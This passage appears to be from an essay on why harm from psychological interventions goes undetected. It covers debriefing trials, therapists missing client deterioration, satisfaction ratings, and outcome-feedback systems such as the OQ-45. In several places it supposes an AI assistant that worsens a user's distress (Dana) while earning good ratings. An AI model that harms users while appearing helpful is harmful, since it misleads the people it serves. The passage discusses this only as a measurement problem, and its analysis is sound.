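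The case for harm is somewhat stronger in a trial of people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing* (Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues, 1996) covered 106 patients, about half of whom were offered a one-hour debriefing, mostly within a day or two of the accident. Those offered debriefing also received a leaflet encouraging them to seek support from family and friends. At four months debriefing had not helped. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports a three-year follow-up of 61 of the patients, 30 from the debriefing group and 31 controls.

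The debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, pain, money trouble and difficulty with everyday life than the controls, and they were more uneasy as car passengers. Six of the 30 described major chronic health problems, compared with one of the 31 controls.

The groups as a whole didn't differ significantly on the Impact of Event Scale, which measures intrusive memories and avoidance of reminders. They did differ among patients who had scored high straight after the accident, roughly the top quarter. Those who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later, while those who weren't improved until they had about as few symptoms as everyone else. This gap had already appeared at four months.

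People usually have this result in mind when they call debriefing harmful, but it is based on about 17 people, eight of them debriefed. The debriefed high scorers also had more serious injuries than the other high scorers. When the researchers adjusted for injuries, the difference between the groups shrank and was only borderline significant. The debriefed group's extra pain is another reason for caution, because that group as a whole had worse arm and leg injuries. Adjusting for injury severity didn't remove the difference in pain, but a single severity score can't fully describe an injury such as a badly broken leg.

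Mayou and colleagues suggested two possible mechanisms. Going over the event so early might interfere with normal recovery, or the advice to talk might have led patients to dwell on the accident rather than put it behind them. They called this speculation, and the trial did not measure either process. The second mechanism is more relevant to Dana, who went over each day's quarrel every night, but nobody has shown that it explains the Oxford trial's result.

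### How patients rated debriefing

The three-year report from Oxford does not include patients' ratings of the debriefing. The best summary of patients' opinions comes from a review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials. The review found that single sessions involving some reliving of the event had no effect on later distress compared with no treatment, although most participants had received the sessions well.

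*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* summarises a later version of the same review, with 11 trials of people who had been through car crashes, violence, miscarriage or difficult births. Six had neutral results and two had negative ones. The trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find harm. That fits a delayed effect, but the burns and road-accident trials were among the longest, and in both the debriefed patients had been more badly hurt to begin with.

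The Cochrane result supports only the claim that most people liked a session that on average did nothing for them, which is more modest than the usual retelling. To show that people can like a session that harms them, researchers would have to report the ratings of patients who did worse separately.

Debriefing also comes in a longer form, designed for groups of emergency workers who already know one another and expect stressful work. It lasts at least two or three hours and follows fixed stages. The evidence on it is less discouraging. *The Effectiveness of Debriefing on the Mental Health of Rescue Teams* describes a trial with 952 American peacekeepers, in which group debriefing had no significant overall effect on PTSD symptoms or depression compared with a stress-management class or no intervention. Among the soldiers most exposed to stressful events, those who were debriefed did better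 than those who took the class. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, found four controlled studies with a significant benefit and one with significant harm, but no consistent benefit overall.

### Troubled teenagers in groups and lessons for whole schools

In a 1999 article, McCord and the psychologists Thomas Dishion and François Poulin discussed the Cambridge-Somerville camps alongside Dishion's experiments with young teenagers at high risk of delinquency. The teenagers who had met in groups to learn self-control later smoked more than those in the control group, and their teachers reported more bad behaviour.

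The proposed mechanism is deviancy training. A boy tells the group about something he stole, the others laugh, and he learns that such stories win him friends. Dishion's team had filmed boys talking with their friends and found that those whose friends laughed at talk of rule-breaking tended to get into more trouble later. The films show this process, but boys choose their friends, so a boy already heading for trouble may have picked friends who laughed at such talk. The group experiment is better evidence that meeting in groups did harm because it used random assignment, though it can't establish that laughter was the cause.

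The peer-group research is about the teenagers' behaviour and adds little on whether they valued the groups. The harm may have come from the other people in the group, which a rating of the leader or the lesson would miss.

Schools have also taught emotional skills to all pupils, including those who have no problems. In MYRIAD, a large British trial of mindfulness lessons in secondary schools, pupils who had the lessons did no better on average than those who had their school's usual social and emotional teaching. In WISE Teens, an Australian study of lessons adapted from a therapy for people with intense emotions, pupils reported more depression and anxiety after the course than a comparison group did, and worse relationships with their parents. One suggested explanation is that such lessons lead some teenagers to pay too much attention to ordinary unhappiness, but neither study was designed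 to test it. These lessons are weaker parallels to an AI assistant than mentoring or debriefing, because they were part of the timetable and the pupils hadn't looked for help.

### Lilienfeld's list

In 2007 the American psychologist Scott Lilienfeld collected cases like these in a list of potentially harmful treatments and argued that identifying them was more urgent than identifying effective ones. He included a treatment, whether or not clients approved of it, if it had harmed clients or people close to them, if the harm lasted beyond a temporary flare-up during treatment, and if independent research teams had found the same harm.

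Lilienfeld divided the list by strength of evidence. He classed debriefing as probably harmful to some people, and peer groups for teenagers with serious behaviour problems as possibly harmful.

The debriefing method on his list was critical incident stress debriefing, a structured method for emergency workers. The burns and road-accident trials tested a shorter session for individual hospital patients who weren't prepared for it. Mayou and colleagues had stressed that difference and warned that their findings might not apply to groups. The peacekeeper trial tested the method on the list and found that it didn't significantly worsen the soldiers' PTSD symptoms or depression overall.

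*Training Implications of Harmful Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Castonguay, Boswell and colleagues, 2010) recommends that every trainee therapist learn Lilienfeld's list and check how extensive and specific the evidence for each entry is. Its example is relaxation training, which makes some anxious clients more anxious. A student who therefore never taught relaxation would be giving up part of the best-supported treatment for generalised anxiety. Lilienfeld hadn't recommended that, and thought relaxation was likely to help some anxious patients.

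In 2021, Williams, Botanov and three colleagues checked the list more systematically, extracting over 560 statistical results from more than 70 studies of the listed treatments (University of Kansas, 2021). John Sakaluk, one of the team, described Lilienfeld's paper as a narrative review, in which a researcher reads the literature and makes a personal judgment of it. The new analysis found that the evidence of harm was weak for some of the treatments, and the team raised the possibility that some of them help. But weak evidence of harm doesn't make a treatment safe, particularly when so few trials measured harm.

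### What people could compare

Researchers usually ask people about help soon after they receive it, and ask what the experience was like. Waiting longer may not make the answers more accurate. About thirty years after the Cambridge-Somerville programme ended, McCord asked the men whether it had helped them. They knew by then how their lives had gone, and most of those who answered still thought it had. They remembered the tutoring and the trips, but did not know how the untreated boys they had been matched with had turned out.

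Harm didn't always take years to appear. Among the road-accident patients, it was measurable within four months. The researchers could see it only because they had a control group, in which the patients with similar early symptoms had got better.

An outcome measure without a control group could have been as misleading as a satisfaction rating. Intrusive memories and avoidance fell over the three years across the Oxford patients as a whole, so a chart of everyone's scores would have made the programme look successful. The meta-analysis of workplace debriefing had the same problem on a larger scale. Many of the studies first collected for it had no usable control group, and those studies found particularly large improvements. The researchers took this as a sign that people had been recovering naturally, and left those studies out.

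Dana's score rose, so a questionnaire would at least have shown that something was wrong. If she had been getting over a break-up, her score would probably have fallen during those two months whatever she did. An assistant that slowed her recovery would then have appeared helpful in both her ratings and the questionnaire.

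## Why therapists and clients missed the decline

The therapist treating L., the depressed man whose scores worsened over thirty sessions, thought L. had improved slightly. Comparing his first and last scores would have shown that he had got worse, even without a control group. Therapists often believe they can manage without the scores. According to *Do We Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010), a common answer when therapists are asked about this is "I know when my clients are worse".

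### What therapists wrote in their notes

Hatfield and colleagues checked this at the counselling centre of a large university in the American Midwest. Clients filled in the OQ-45 before every session. The therapists scored the forms themselves, often after the session, and the centre had no system to alert them when a score got worse. The researchers could therefore find sessions where a client had arrived much worse than at the first session, and read what the therapist wrote afterwards.

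Over five years, 4,253 clients had at least two scores. Of these, 386 (9 percent) started in the clinical range, which begins at 64 points, and later scored at least 14 points worse. The researchers drew 214 of these cases at random and discarded almost two-thirds, mostly because the client had seen a different therapist at the first session. That left 70 notes, all from clients' first ten sessions.

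Remembering how someone was a month or two ago is hard, so the researchers also looked for declines that should have been easy to spot. They found 187 cases in which a client's score jumped by 30 points or more from one session to the next, and read 41 notes that met their criteria.

| What the note contained | At least 14 points worse than at the start (70 notes) | At least 30 points worse than at the previous session (41 notes) |
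|---|---|---|
| A statement that the client was worse | 15 | 13 |
| A statement that nothing had changed | 6 | 2 |
| A statement that the client was better | 2 | 0 |
| The OQ-45 score | 6 | 5 |
| Nothing about progress | 41 | 25 |

The last column totals 45 because some notes fell into more than one category. Therapists recorded the decline in 21 percent of the first set of notes and 32 percent of the second. If the therapists who copied down the score also understood it, the figure for the first set rises to 30 percent, or 21 notes.

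Even those 21 notes contain few signs that therapists changed their approach. Seven described only what the client had talked about, and five recorded that treatment would continue as before. One mentioned exploring the deterioration, and none mentioned discussing the working relationship with the client.

The researchers also wrote to 300 American psychologists to ask how they knew when a client had got worse. Only 36 sent usable answers. Of these, 32 said they relied at least partly on worsening symptoms, but only four mentioned a rating scale.

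### Whether a silent note means an unnoticed decline

A therapist may know that a client is worse but record only that they discussed her break-up. Hatfield and colleagues assumed that therapists generally followed good practice and recorded a decline when they saw one, but acknowledged that nothing guaranteed this.

A lot depends on that assumption. Therapists would have noticed half of the 70 declines if 14 of the 41 silent notes came from therapists who noticed but didn't say so. That is about one in three, which seems quite possible. If all 41 came from such therapists, the total noticed would be 62 of the 70 declines, or 89 percent. So the notes don't show whether therapists missed most declines or only a few.

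The strongest evidence is the eight notes from the first set that recorded no change or an improvement, but some of those therapists may have been right. A 14-point rise is only just outside measurement error, and a client with nine later scores had nine chances to cross that threshold through error or one bad week. The 30-point jumps are much too large for that, since one standard error is about 7 points. But a sudden jump probably has an obvious cause, and a therapist might record the cause and leave out the comparison.

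The selection of cases may also have made the therapists look worse than they were. Clients in an emergency could walk in and see whoever was available, and the researchers discarded those sessions because the therapist had changed. The discarded sessions probably included some of the most visible declines. One researcher also classified all the notes, knowing that every client in the sample had a worse score.

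Still, a therapist who noticed a decline and didn't write it down would have had to rely on memory alone a month later. Other evidence suggests that therapists do miss declines. For example, in one contest, an algorithm was much better than therapists at predicting which clients would end up worse.

### Three points a session

A slow decline is harder to notice than a sudden one. Suppose a client's OQ-45 score worsens by 3 points each session.

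| Session | Score | Change since the last session | Change since the first session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | – | – |
| 2 | 69 | +3 | +3 |
| 3 | 72 | +3 | +6 |
| 4 | 75 | +3 | +9 |
| 5 | 78 | +3 | +12 |
| 6 | 81 | +3 | +15 |

No single step looks alarming, but after five steps the client has passed the 14-point threshold. A therapist who asks "How have you been since last week?" learns only about the weekly change in the third column and can miss the decline shown in the fourth.

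Real scores would be noisier. With a standard error of about 7 points, a true worsening of 3 points would look like an improvement about a third of the time. A therapist who compared each score only with the previous one would see the client improve some weeks and worsen in others. Comparing each score with the first session's works much better, but it still takes time. At session 6, when the true rise is 15 points, the chance that the measured rise reaches 14 is only slightly more than 50 percent. By session 8 it is about 84 percent.

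Therapists who rely on memory must make the same comparison without the numbers. The psychologists who answered the postal survey averaged 21 hours a week with clients, so between one client's first and sixth weekly sessions, such a therapist would spend about a hundred hours with other clients. Hatfield and colleagues wonder whether judging change over that time is "a nearly impossible task".

The steps can be even smaller with an assistant. A 15-point rise in Dana's score over her sixty nights would average a quarter of a point a night.

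### How therapists rate their own results

Many therapists who can't tell which clients are getting worse apparently don't assume that any are. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked 129 psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors and other therapists in private practice to compare their own skill with that of others in the same profession. On average, they placed themselves at the 80th percentile. A quarter chose the 90th or above, and nobody chose below the 50th.

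This is more plausible than it sounds, because only 26 percent of the people approached replied. If those were the best quarter of their professions, their true average would be around the 87th percentile. Nothing suggests that they were, but Walfish and colleagues couldn't check, because they had no data on how the respondents' clients fared.

On average, the therapists also estimated that 77 percent of their clients improved and 3.7 percent got worse. The researchers compare this with a study of some 6,000 patients in routine care, in which about a third improved and 8 percent deteriorated. The gap for improvement is more than 40 percentage points, although the therapists were judging "significant symptom reduction" by eye and the study used a stricter statistical test. The gap for deterioration is about 4 points, and Thorpe's figure for an English health service programme, 3.1 percent,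 is slightly below the therapists' estimate.

Almost half of the therapists (48 percent) said that none of their clients got worse. If the true rate is 8 percent and clients' results are independent, the chance that none of a therapist's n clients deteriorate is 0.92 to the power n, which is 19 percent for 20 clients and under 2 percent for 50. Some of these therapists could have been right, particularly if they were thinking only of recent clients, but probably not half of them.

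Therapists who do notice a decline may explain it away. *We Just Did Not Get on* (von Below, 2020) re-examines interviews with patients aged 18 to 25 in psychoanalytic therapy in Stockholm, and with some of their therapists. Patients whose therapy had gone badly said they had not been understood, while therapists of patients who hadn't improved described the patients as uncommitted. In von Below's account, the therapists had underestimated how serious the problems were and then worked at the wrong level. The comparison covers only eight patients whose therapists gave interviews, and a patient could easily be uncommitted while the therapist was also inattentive.

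Therapists may also miss a decline because they expect symptoms to worsen during treatment. Many consider this natural, and some consider it necessary, according to research cited in *Deterioration in mental health* (Låver, McAleavey and colleagues, 2026). Sometimes they are right, since treatment that has people face their fears usually upsets them at first. But a therapist with this view can take months of decline as a good sign, unless they decide in advance how long the worsening should last.

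### What clients keep to themselves

Clients know much more about their own week than their therapists do, but they don't always share what they know. Låver and colleagues interviewed 15 Norwegian outpatients about what getting worse was like, and many said they hid it. Some were protecting their families. Others kept things from their therapists because they felt ashamed, weren't ready, or didn't know what they were allowed to bring up. In earlier studies, clients also held back out of politeness or because they didn't want to burden the therapist.

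One patient had seen the same therapist for years and trusted them. The patient at first said they told the therapist how things really were, but when the interviewer pressed, admitted to unintentionally underreporting problems: "I've tried to convince myself that things are better than they really are."

Questionnaires don't fully solve this. One woman told the interviewer that she was improving, based on her questionnaire results. She later explained that she skipped the questionnaires when she felt particularly bad because she was afraid of what her answers might disclose, so her chart recorded her better weeks. Another patient, though, found it easier to be honest on the form than face to face because he was so used to hiding his symptoms in conversation.

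Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is. Låver and colleagues cite an online survey by Love and Farber in which 84 percent of respondents said they had been dishonest about at least one topic in therapy, and about a third thought that holding back had hurt their progress. But a single lie about drinking would put someone in the 84 percent, so we can't tell from that figure how many people pretend to be getting better. Some certainly do. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, describes a video by a girl who always lies to her therapist so that the therapist will think she is improving.

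People may feel less need to be polite to an AI assistant, but someone who has persuaded herself that she is fine will tell the assistant that too.

### How clients misjudge their own progress

Getting worse can damage the judgment a person needs to notice the decline. Patients in the Norwegian interviews described losing perspective as they got worse and pulling back from partners, family and friends. One had stopped sleeping and eating, and by the end could no longer make sense of what was happening. The patient's younger sister finally insisted that it couldn't go on. People who withdraw lose touch with those best placed to see the change, as Dana did when she stopped ringing her sister.

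Even people who are thinking clearly make predictable mistakes. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (Lilienfeld et al., 2014) lists 26 ways a useless treatment can seem effective and traces them to four general errors. People take what they observe at face value (naive realism), look for evidence that fits their beliefs (confirmation bias), see causes in coincidences (illusory causation) and overrate their own influence (the illusion of control). The paper is mainly about professionals, but clients can make the same errors about their own treatment.

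Clients may misremember how bad they felt when therapy began. On a scale where higher scores are worse, a client who started at 70 and is now at 80 is 10 points worse. If she remembers the first weeks as a 90, she will sincerely report a 10-point improvement. She may remember them that way because people usually seek help at a bad moment and the worst days are the easiest to recall. Clients may also overrate therapy because of the effort they put into it. Someone who has given up a year of Tuesday evenings and a good deal of money would find it painful to conclude that none of it helped, and people tend to value what they have worked for. This effect, called effort justification, is probably weaker for a cheap assistant that is available at any hour.

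Relief is more relevant to assistants. The client whose score rises by 3 points a session could still leave each one with her distress 10 points lower for the evening. She would arrive at the first session at 66 and leave at 56, and by the sixth she would arrive at 81 and leave at 71. She could truthfully say after every session that it had helped, even though she left the sixth more distressed than when she arrived at the first.

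These numbers don't show how the sessions affected her between visits. The sessions might have caused the rise, slowed it or had no effect on it. The client can't tell either, just as people who had a debriefing couldn't.

A client can also be right to approve of therapy even if her score has worsened. Låver and colleagues mention a study in which patients with poor scores had become more aware of their problems than patients with good scores. Someone who used to ignore her feelings may tick "often" instead of "rarely" because she has started to notice them. In that case her score is misleading, and her own opinion is the better guide.

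### Asking clients whether therapy harmed them

Some researchers have asked clients directly whether therapy harmed them. A national survey in England asked patients whether they agreed with the statement "I have experienced lasting bad effects from the treatment." Of 14,587 people who were in treatment for anxiety or depression, or had recently left it, about 5 percent agreed. The researchers added the word "lasting" after interviews in which patients distinguished between being upset for a while during therapy and being worse off afterwards.

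*Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions* (McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues, 2021) reported answers to the same statement from people who had finished treatment in specialist services, which see more severe cases. Fourteen percent agreed, and another 14 percent were neutral.

Only 662 of the 4,462 people who received this second survey returned it. If none of the others had been harmed, the rate of harm would be 2 percent. Older people were over-represented among those who replied and were less likely to report bad effects, but adjusting for age raises the share who agreed or were neutral only from 27 to 29 percent. A larger unknown is whether people with a grievance were more or less likely to return the survey.

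The 5 percent in the first survey may match the usual estimate that 5 to 10 percent of clients deteriorate only by coincidence, because the two figures might not describe the same people. To agree with the survey's statement, a client had to notice a lasting problem and blame the treatment for it. A client who got worse without noticing would disagree, and so would one who noticed but blamed a divorce. A client who lost trust in doctors might agree even though their depression had lifted.

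McQuaid and colleagues also asked whether patients had discussed their progress with their therapist. Among those who said no or weren't sure, 48 percent reported bad effects or were neutral, compared with 21 percent of those who said yes. The difference shrank but remained when the researchers took other aspects of care into account. Talking about progress may help therapists catch problems in time. But people who were unhappy with their therapy may also have remembered fewer such talks, or therapists may have avoided the subject when things were going badly.

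### How much satisfaction reveals

Clients' opinions are still useful. *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items* (Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues, 2023) compared satisfaction at the end of treatment with two outcome measures in 467 Norwegian outpatients. Satisfaction correlated at 0.46 with improvement in symptoms and at 0.53 with how well people functioned afterwards. The first figure is somewhat higher than the 0.36 that *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* found at the same clinic.

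Suppose satisfaction and symptom change both follow bell curves. Among the tenth of patients whose symptoms worsened most, about 18 percent would still be more satisfied than the typical patient if the correlation is 0.46, and about 25 percent if it is 0.36. The share would be 50 percent if satisfaction had nothing to do with symptoms.

A clinic could also use dissatisfaction as a warning. By the same calculation, if it followed up the least satisfied tenth of its patients, it would reach between 25 and 30 percent of the patients who had done worst, compared with 10 percent if it picked the same number at random. That is a real gain from a four-question survey, but the clinic would still miss at least 70 percent of them.

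The true figures could be less favourable. Patients answered the satisfaction and symptom questions at the same time, so being in a good mood that day would probably have improved their answers to both and raised the correlation. Satisfaction scores were also missing for people who never returned the final questionnaires. Many patients scored near the top of the scale, and in the 2023 sample 14.5 percent gave the highest possible score, which leaves no way to tell them apart.

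Interviews from the Stockholm project are consistent with the correlations. The researchers identified 20 patients whose symptoms had stayed the same or worsened, and seven who were mostly dissatisfied with their therapy. At least 16 of the 20 weren't among the seven. Some of those 16 may also have been dissatisfied, because the researchers had chosen the seven from the interviews available earlier in the project.

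The Norwegian questionnaire has an advantage over most ratings of AI assistants. Two of its four questions are whether the service met the patient's needs and whether it helped them deal more effectively with their problems. To answer, patients have to think about the whole treatment and their life outside it, whereas Dana could press the thumbs-up button without thinking about either. Patients' answers should therefore correlate somewhat with their symptoms.

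## How repeated measurement caught the decline

Michael Lambert, a psychologist at Brigham Young University, started tracking clients week by week because of a consulting job with a large American health insurer. Lambert recalls in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015) that the company wanted to know how its patients were doing. It also hoped to save money by having case managers leave most therapists alone and concentrate on clients who weren't responding. Lambert's group began developing the OQ-45 questionnaire in 1992 and later built a warning system around it.

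### From a questionnaire to an alert

Before each session, clients spend about five minutes answering the OQ-45 about their past week. Software scores it and sends the therapist a report within seconds. The report charts every score since the first session, so the therapist doesn't have to remember how the client was a month ago. It also compares the client with earlier clients who started with similar scores.

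To work out how such clients usually progress, researchers used session-by-session scores from 11,492 patients in clinics, counselling centres and other services, according to Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007). They sorted the patients by starting score into 50 groups of at least 220 people and calculated an expected recovery curve for each group. The curves fall quickly at first and then flatten. Each curve has a tolerance band around it, based on how widely patients' scores varied, and the therapist receives a coloured message depending on where the latest score lies:

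- green if the client is progressing roughly as expected
- yellow if the score is among the worst 15 percent for comparable clients at that session
- red if it is among the worst 10 percent, with advice to consider a different approach
- blue if the client is doing unusually well

Yellow and red messages both count as alerts. The yellow line is about 14 points above the expected score, and 14 points is also the usual threshold for reliable change. Because most clients improve, a client's score can be 14 points above the expected score well before it is 14 points above her starting score. Suppose that people who start at 66, like the client whose score rose by 3 points a session, usually fall to 58 by the sixth session.

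| Session | Her score | Expected score | Yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 66 | – |
| 2 | 69 | 63 | 77 |
| 3 | 72 | 61 | 75 |
| 4 | 75 | 60 | 74 |
| 5 | 78 | 59 | 73 |
| 6 | 81 | 58 | 72 |

She triggers an alert at session 4, when her score is 9 points worse than at the start. A comparison with her first score alone would not have detected the decline until session 6.

An alert doesn't show what has gone wrong, so the client fills in a second questionnaire. Its 40 items cover the working relationship with the therapist (the alliance), motivation, social support and recent events in the client's life. One item is "My therapist seems glad to see me." The therapist receives a list of the worrying answers with suggested responses, and a decision tree that also covers the diagnosis and whether to refer the client for medication. Lambert reports that about a third of flagged clients have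 problems within the therapy, a third outside it, and a third both.

In one of Lambert's examples, a student who was about to get married kept asking her therapist's opinion of wedding dresses. The therapist thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then her score triggered an alert, and the second questionnaire showed a lack of social support. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a session with the parents.

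### Clinicians' rules and statistical rules

Instead of using recovery curves, a clinic could ask experienced therapists to write the rules for alerts. They might agree to flag anyone who is 14 points worse than at the start, or who hasn't improved by the eighth session. Such rules are easy to explain and don't require thousands of old records. But they depend on the therapists' impression of how clients normally progress, and therapists tend to overestimate how many of their clients improve.

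A statistical rule uses the records to define what counts as normal, so it can pick out a client who hasn't got worse, such as someone who started at 90 and is still at 88 when comparable clients have fallen to 72. Lambert found that adding the client's diagnosis, age or sex, the type of treatment or the therapist's experience hardly improved predictions based on the starting score and the early change in scores.

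### Forty therapists against an algorithm

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared the statistical rule with therapists' judgment. After every session for three weeks, twenty trainees and twenty experienced professionals recorded whether they expected the client to end therapy worse off, and whether the client was worse that day than at the start. They knew that the OQ-45 would be used to measure the outcome, how large a change counted as deterioration, and that about 8 percent of clients would probably deteriorate, but they didn't see the scores.

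The researchers followed 550 clients until they finished therapy, by which time about 40 had deteriorated. The therapists had predicted that three clients would deteriorate and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, and the professionals identified none of the clients who deteriorated. The algorithm flagged all the clients who ended worse, 85 percent of them by their third session. In Lambert's later accounts, the algorithm's success rate varies between 77 and 90 percent.

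The 100 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because the yellow line is about 14 points above a curve that slopes downwards. Nearly anyone who ends 14 points worse than they started must have crossed it by the last session. The 85 percent figure is more useful because many of those clients would have had sessions left for the therapist to try something else.

It was more reasonable than it looks for the therapists to predict that only three clients would deteriorate. When only 8 percent of clients do, a therapist who is unsure about every client will be right most often by predicting that none will. The therapists wrongly predicted deterioration for two clients and missed 39 who did deteriorate, so they were right about 509 of the 550, or 93 percent. The algorithm raised many false alarms, and Lambert puts the usual accuracy of such systems at about 80 percent. The therapists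 were more accurate by that measure, but a therapist who never predicts deterioration can't identify the clients who need help.

In answering the other question, the therapists correctly identified 16 clients who had got worse since starting treatment, but they didn't take this as a sign that those clients would end up worse. Lambert thinks their predictions would have improved markedly if they had. The therapists seem to have expected these declines to pass. They also missed other declines, and sometimes thought clients had improved when the clients were reporting more symptoms than at the start.

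### How many alerts are wrong

Lambert estimates that the OQ-45 system typically flags 88 percent of the clients who deteriorate and classifies about 80 percent of all clients correctly. Applied to 1,000 clients, of whom 8 percent deteriorate, those figures give the following results:

| | Deteriorated | Didn't deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 70 | 190 | 260 |
| No alert | 10 | 730 | 740 |
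| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 260 alerts are correct, or 27 percent. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of clients who deteriorate (0.08), s is the share of those clients who are flagged (0.88), and f is the share of the other clients who are flagged by mistake (190 of 920, or 0.21). Most alerts are wrong because 21 percent of the 920 clients who don't deteriorate is more people than 88 percent of the 80 who do. Lambert estimates that about 20 percent of alerts are correct, close to what the formula gives if 5 percent of clients deteriorate. The absence of an alert is much more informative, since only 10 of the 740 unflagged clients got worse.

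*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in English health services that provides a check on the alerts. Therapists of the 1,057 patients in the control group never saw any alerts, so the alerts couldn't have changed the treatment. The software would have flagged 610 of these patients, and 68 of those deteriorated, so only 11 percent of the alerts would have been correct. The flagged group would have included 89 percent of the 76 patients who deteriorated, but picking 610 patients at random would have included 58 percent.

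The system flagged so many people partly because it checked them so often. Patients filled in one questionnaire on depression and another on anxiety at each session, and an unusually bad score on either triggered an alert. At any one session, about 10 percent of comparable patients would score badly enough on each questionnaire to trigger one. A patient who attended about six sessions would have roughly ten checks after the first session. If those checks were independent, 65 percent of ordinary patients would trigger at least one alert. The real figure is lower because one person's scores tend to be similar from week to week, but frequent checking can clearly produce alerts for half the clinic's patients even when each check flags only 10 percent.

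A false alarm about deterioration can still be useful. In trials by Lambert's group, among flagged clients whose therapists received no alerts, 20 percent deteriorated and 22 percent had a good outcome. Most of the rest ended up roughly where they started, so reviewing their treatment would still have been worthwhile. In the English control group, however, 52 percent of flagged patients reliably improved without anyone acting on an alert.

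### Whether alerts improved outcomes

Lambert's group ran a series of trials, mostly at a university counselling centre. The same therapists usually saw some clients with feedback and others without it, so better therapists in one group couldn't explain a difference between them. Feedback made little difference to clients who were progressing as expected. The combined results of the first five trials show that flagged clients did better with it.

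| Feedback | Flagged clients who deteriorated |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Alerts to the therapist | 15% |
| Alerts to the therapist and the client | 12% |
| Alerts to the therapist and the follow-up questionnaire | 8% |

A later analysis of six trials estimated the rate at 5.5 percent for feedback with the follow-up questionnaire. By that estimate, using the full system with about seven flagged clients would prevent one from deteriorating.

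When the alert came, flagged clients were on average about 10 points worse than at the start. Even without feedback, they recovered almost to their starting level, so a clinic with no control group would have credited the alerts with this recovery too.

Not all the comparisons were randomised, however. According to Lambert and Shimokawa, in *Collecting Client Feedback* (2011), some of the pooled results compared clients who had feedback with a control group of clients from earlier studies. Lambert is also a partner in the company that sells the software.

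The trial by Delgadillo and colleagues tested a different system on a larger scale, with 2,233 patients and 77 therapists in eight English health service organisations. The researchers randomised therapists rather than patients, so that no therapist had to use alerts with some patients and disregard them with others. Therapists in the feedback group had a day's training. They were supposed to discuss each alert with the patient and bring flagged cases to their clinical supervisor. Control therapists also had charts of their patients' scores, but no recovery curves or alerts. The trial therefore measured what the alerts and training added to a service that already monitored everyone.

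Among flagged patients, 6.5 percent deteriorated with feedback and 11.1 percent without. For all patients, the rates were 4.2 and 7.2 percent. Flagged patients in the feedback group also ended with slightly milder depression, scoring about one point lower on a scale of 0 to 27 after adjusting for their starting scores. The adjusted odds of reliable improvement didn't differ significantly between the groups. The therapists had volunteered, and the researchers didn't measure how closely they followed the instructions.

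When researchers combine all the trials, the benefit looks smaller. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (De Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 among flagged clients. Given the spread of OQ-45 scores in American outpatient clinics, 0.17 standard deviations is about 4 points. In the 26 studies with data on deterioration, 4.6 percent of patients deteriorated with feedback and 5.4 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

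Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues (2016) were more sceptical in their Cochrane review, *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs)*. They found no overall effect of feedback on outcomes, though they did find a small one, of about 0.22 standard deviations, among flagged clients. They called for better research, with follow-up beyond six months and attention to possible harm from the monitoring itself. According to Delgadillo and colleagues, a later trial found that feedback may have made outcomes worse for flagged patients with certain personality disorders.

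*Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten meta-analyses and described the overall effects as small to medium. Despite the favourable findings, many services made little use of feedback.

### Why the results differ

Reviews have often included different sets of studies. De Jong and colleagues applied their own statistical method to the studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Lambert's group and found an effect of 0.36 standard deviations among flagged clients. This was about twice their figure for all studies and close to what Lambert's group had reported, so the gap between the two meta-analyses was due to the choice of studies, not the calculations. The Cochrane reviewers covered only common mental disorders and left out some studies of other conditions.

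Results also differed by feedback system. De Jong and colleagues found almost no benefit for flagged clients from PCOMS, a system in which clients answer four questions about how they are doing and four about the session, usually with the therapist in the room. But across all clients, PCOMS did better than the OQ-45 system. Systems that followed an alert with a questionnaire about possible causes had the largest effect on flagged clients, at 0.36, compared with 0.12 for alerts based on recovery curves alone and 0.04 for plain scores. These comparisons are between studies that differed in other ways too, but they suggest that therapists benefit from help working out what to do.

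Therapists also have to use the feedback. In one Dutch trial, only half of them did, and only their clients benefited. Therapists who choose to read the reports may be more attentive in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reading them helped the clients. In an American trial at two sites, feedback had no effect at the site that never got the system working properly.

The most serious problem is that many trials used the same questionnaire to guide the therapist and to judge the result. De Jong and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 when the feedback questionnaire was also the outcome measure, and 0.08 when researchers used a separate one. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a trial protocol, lists this among the field's weaknesses. A therapist who sees the answers every week may concentrate on the problems the questionnaire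 covers. Clients may also adjust their answers once they know the therapist will read and discuss them.

In the PCOMS studies, feedback appeared to improve outcomes by 0.35 standard deviations on the four-item scale that clients often fill in with the therapist present, and by 0.15 on other outcome measures. The short scale may be more sensitive to change, but clients could also be reporting more improvement out of politeness. An outcome measure that the helper sees and tries to improve can develop some of the same problems as a satisfaction rating.

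### What the scores leave out

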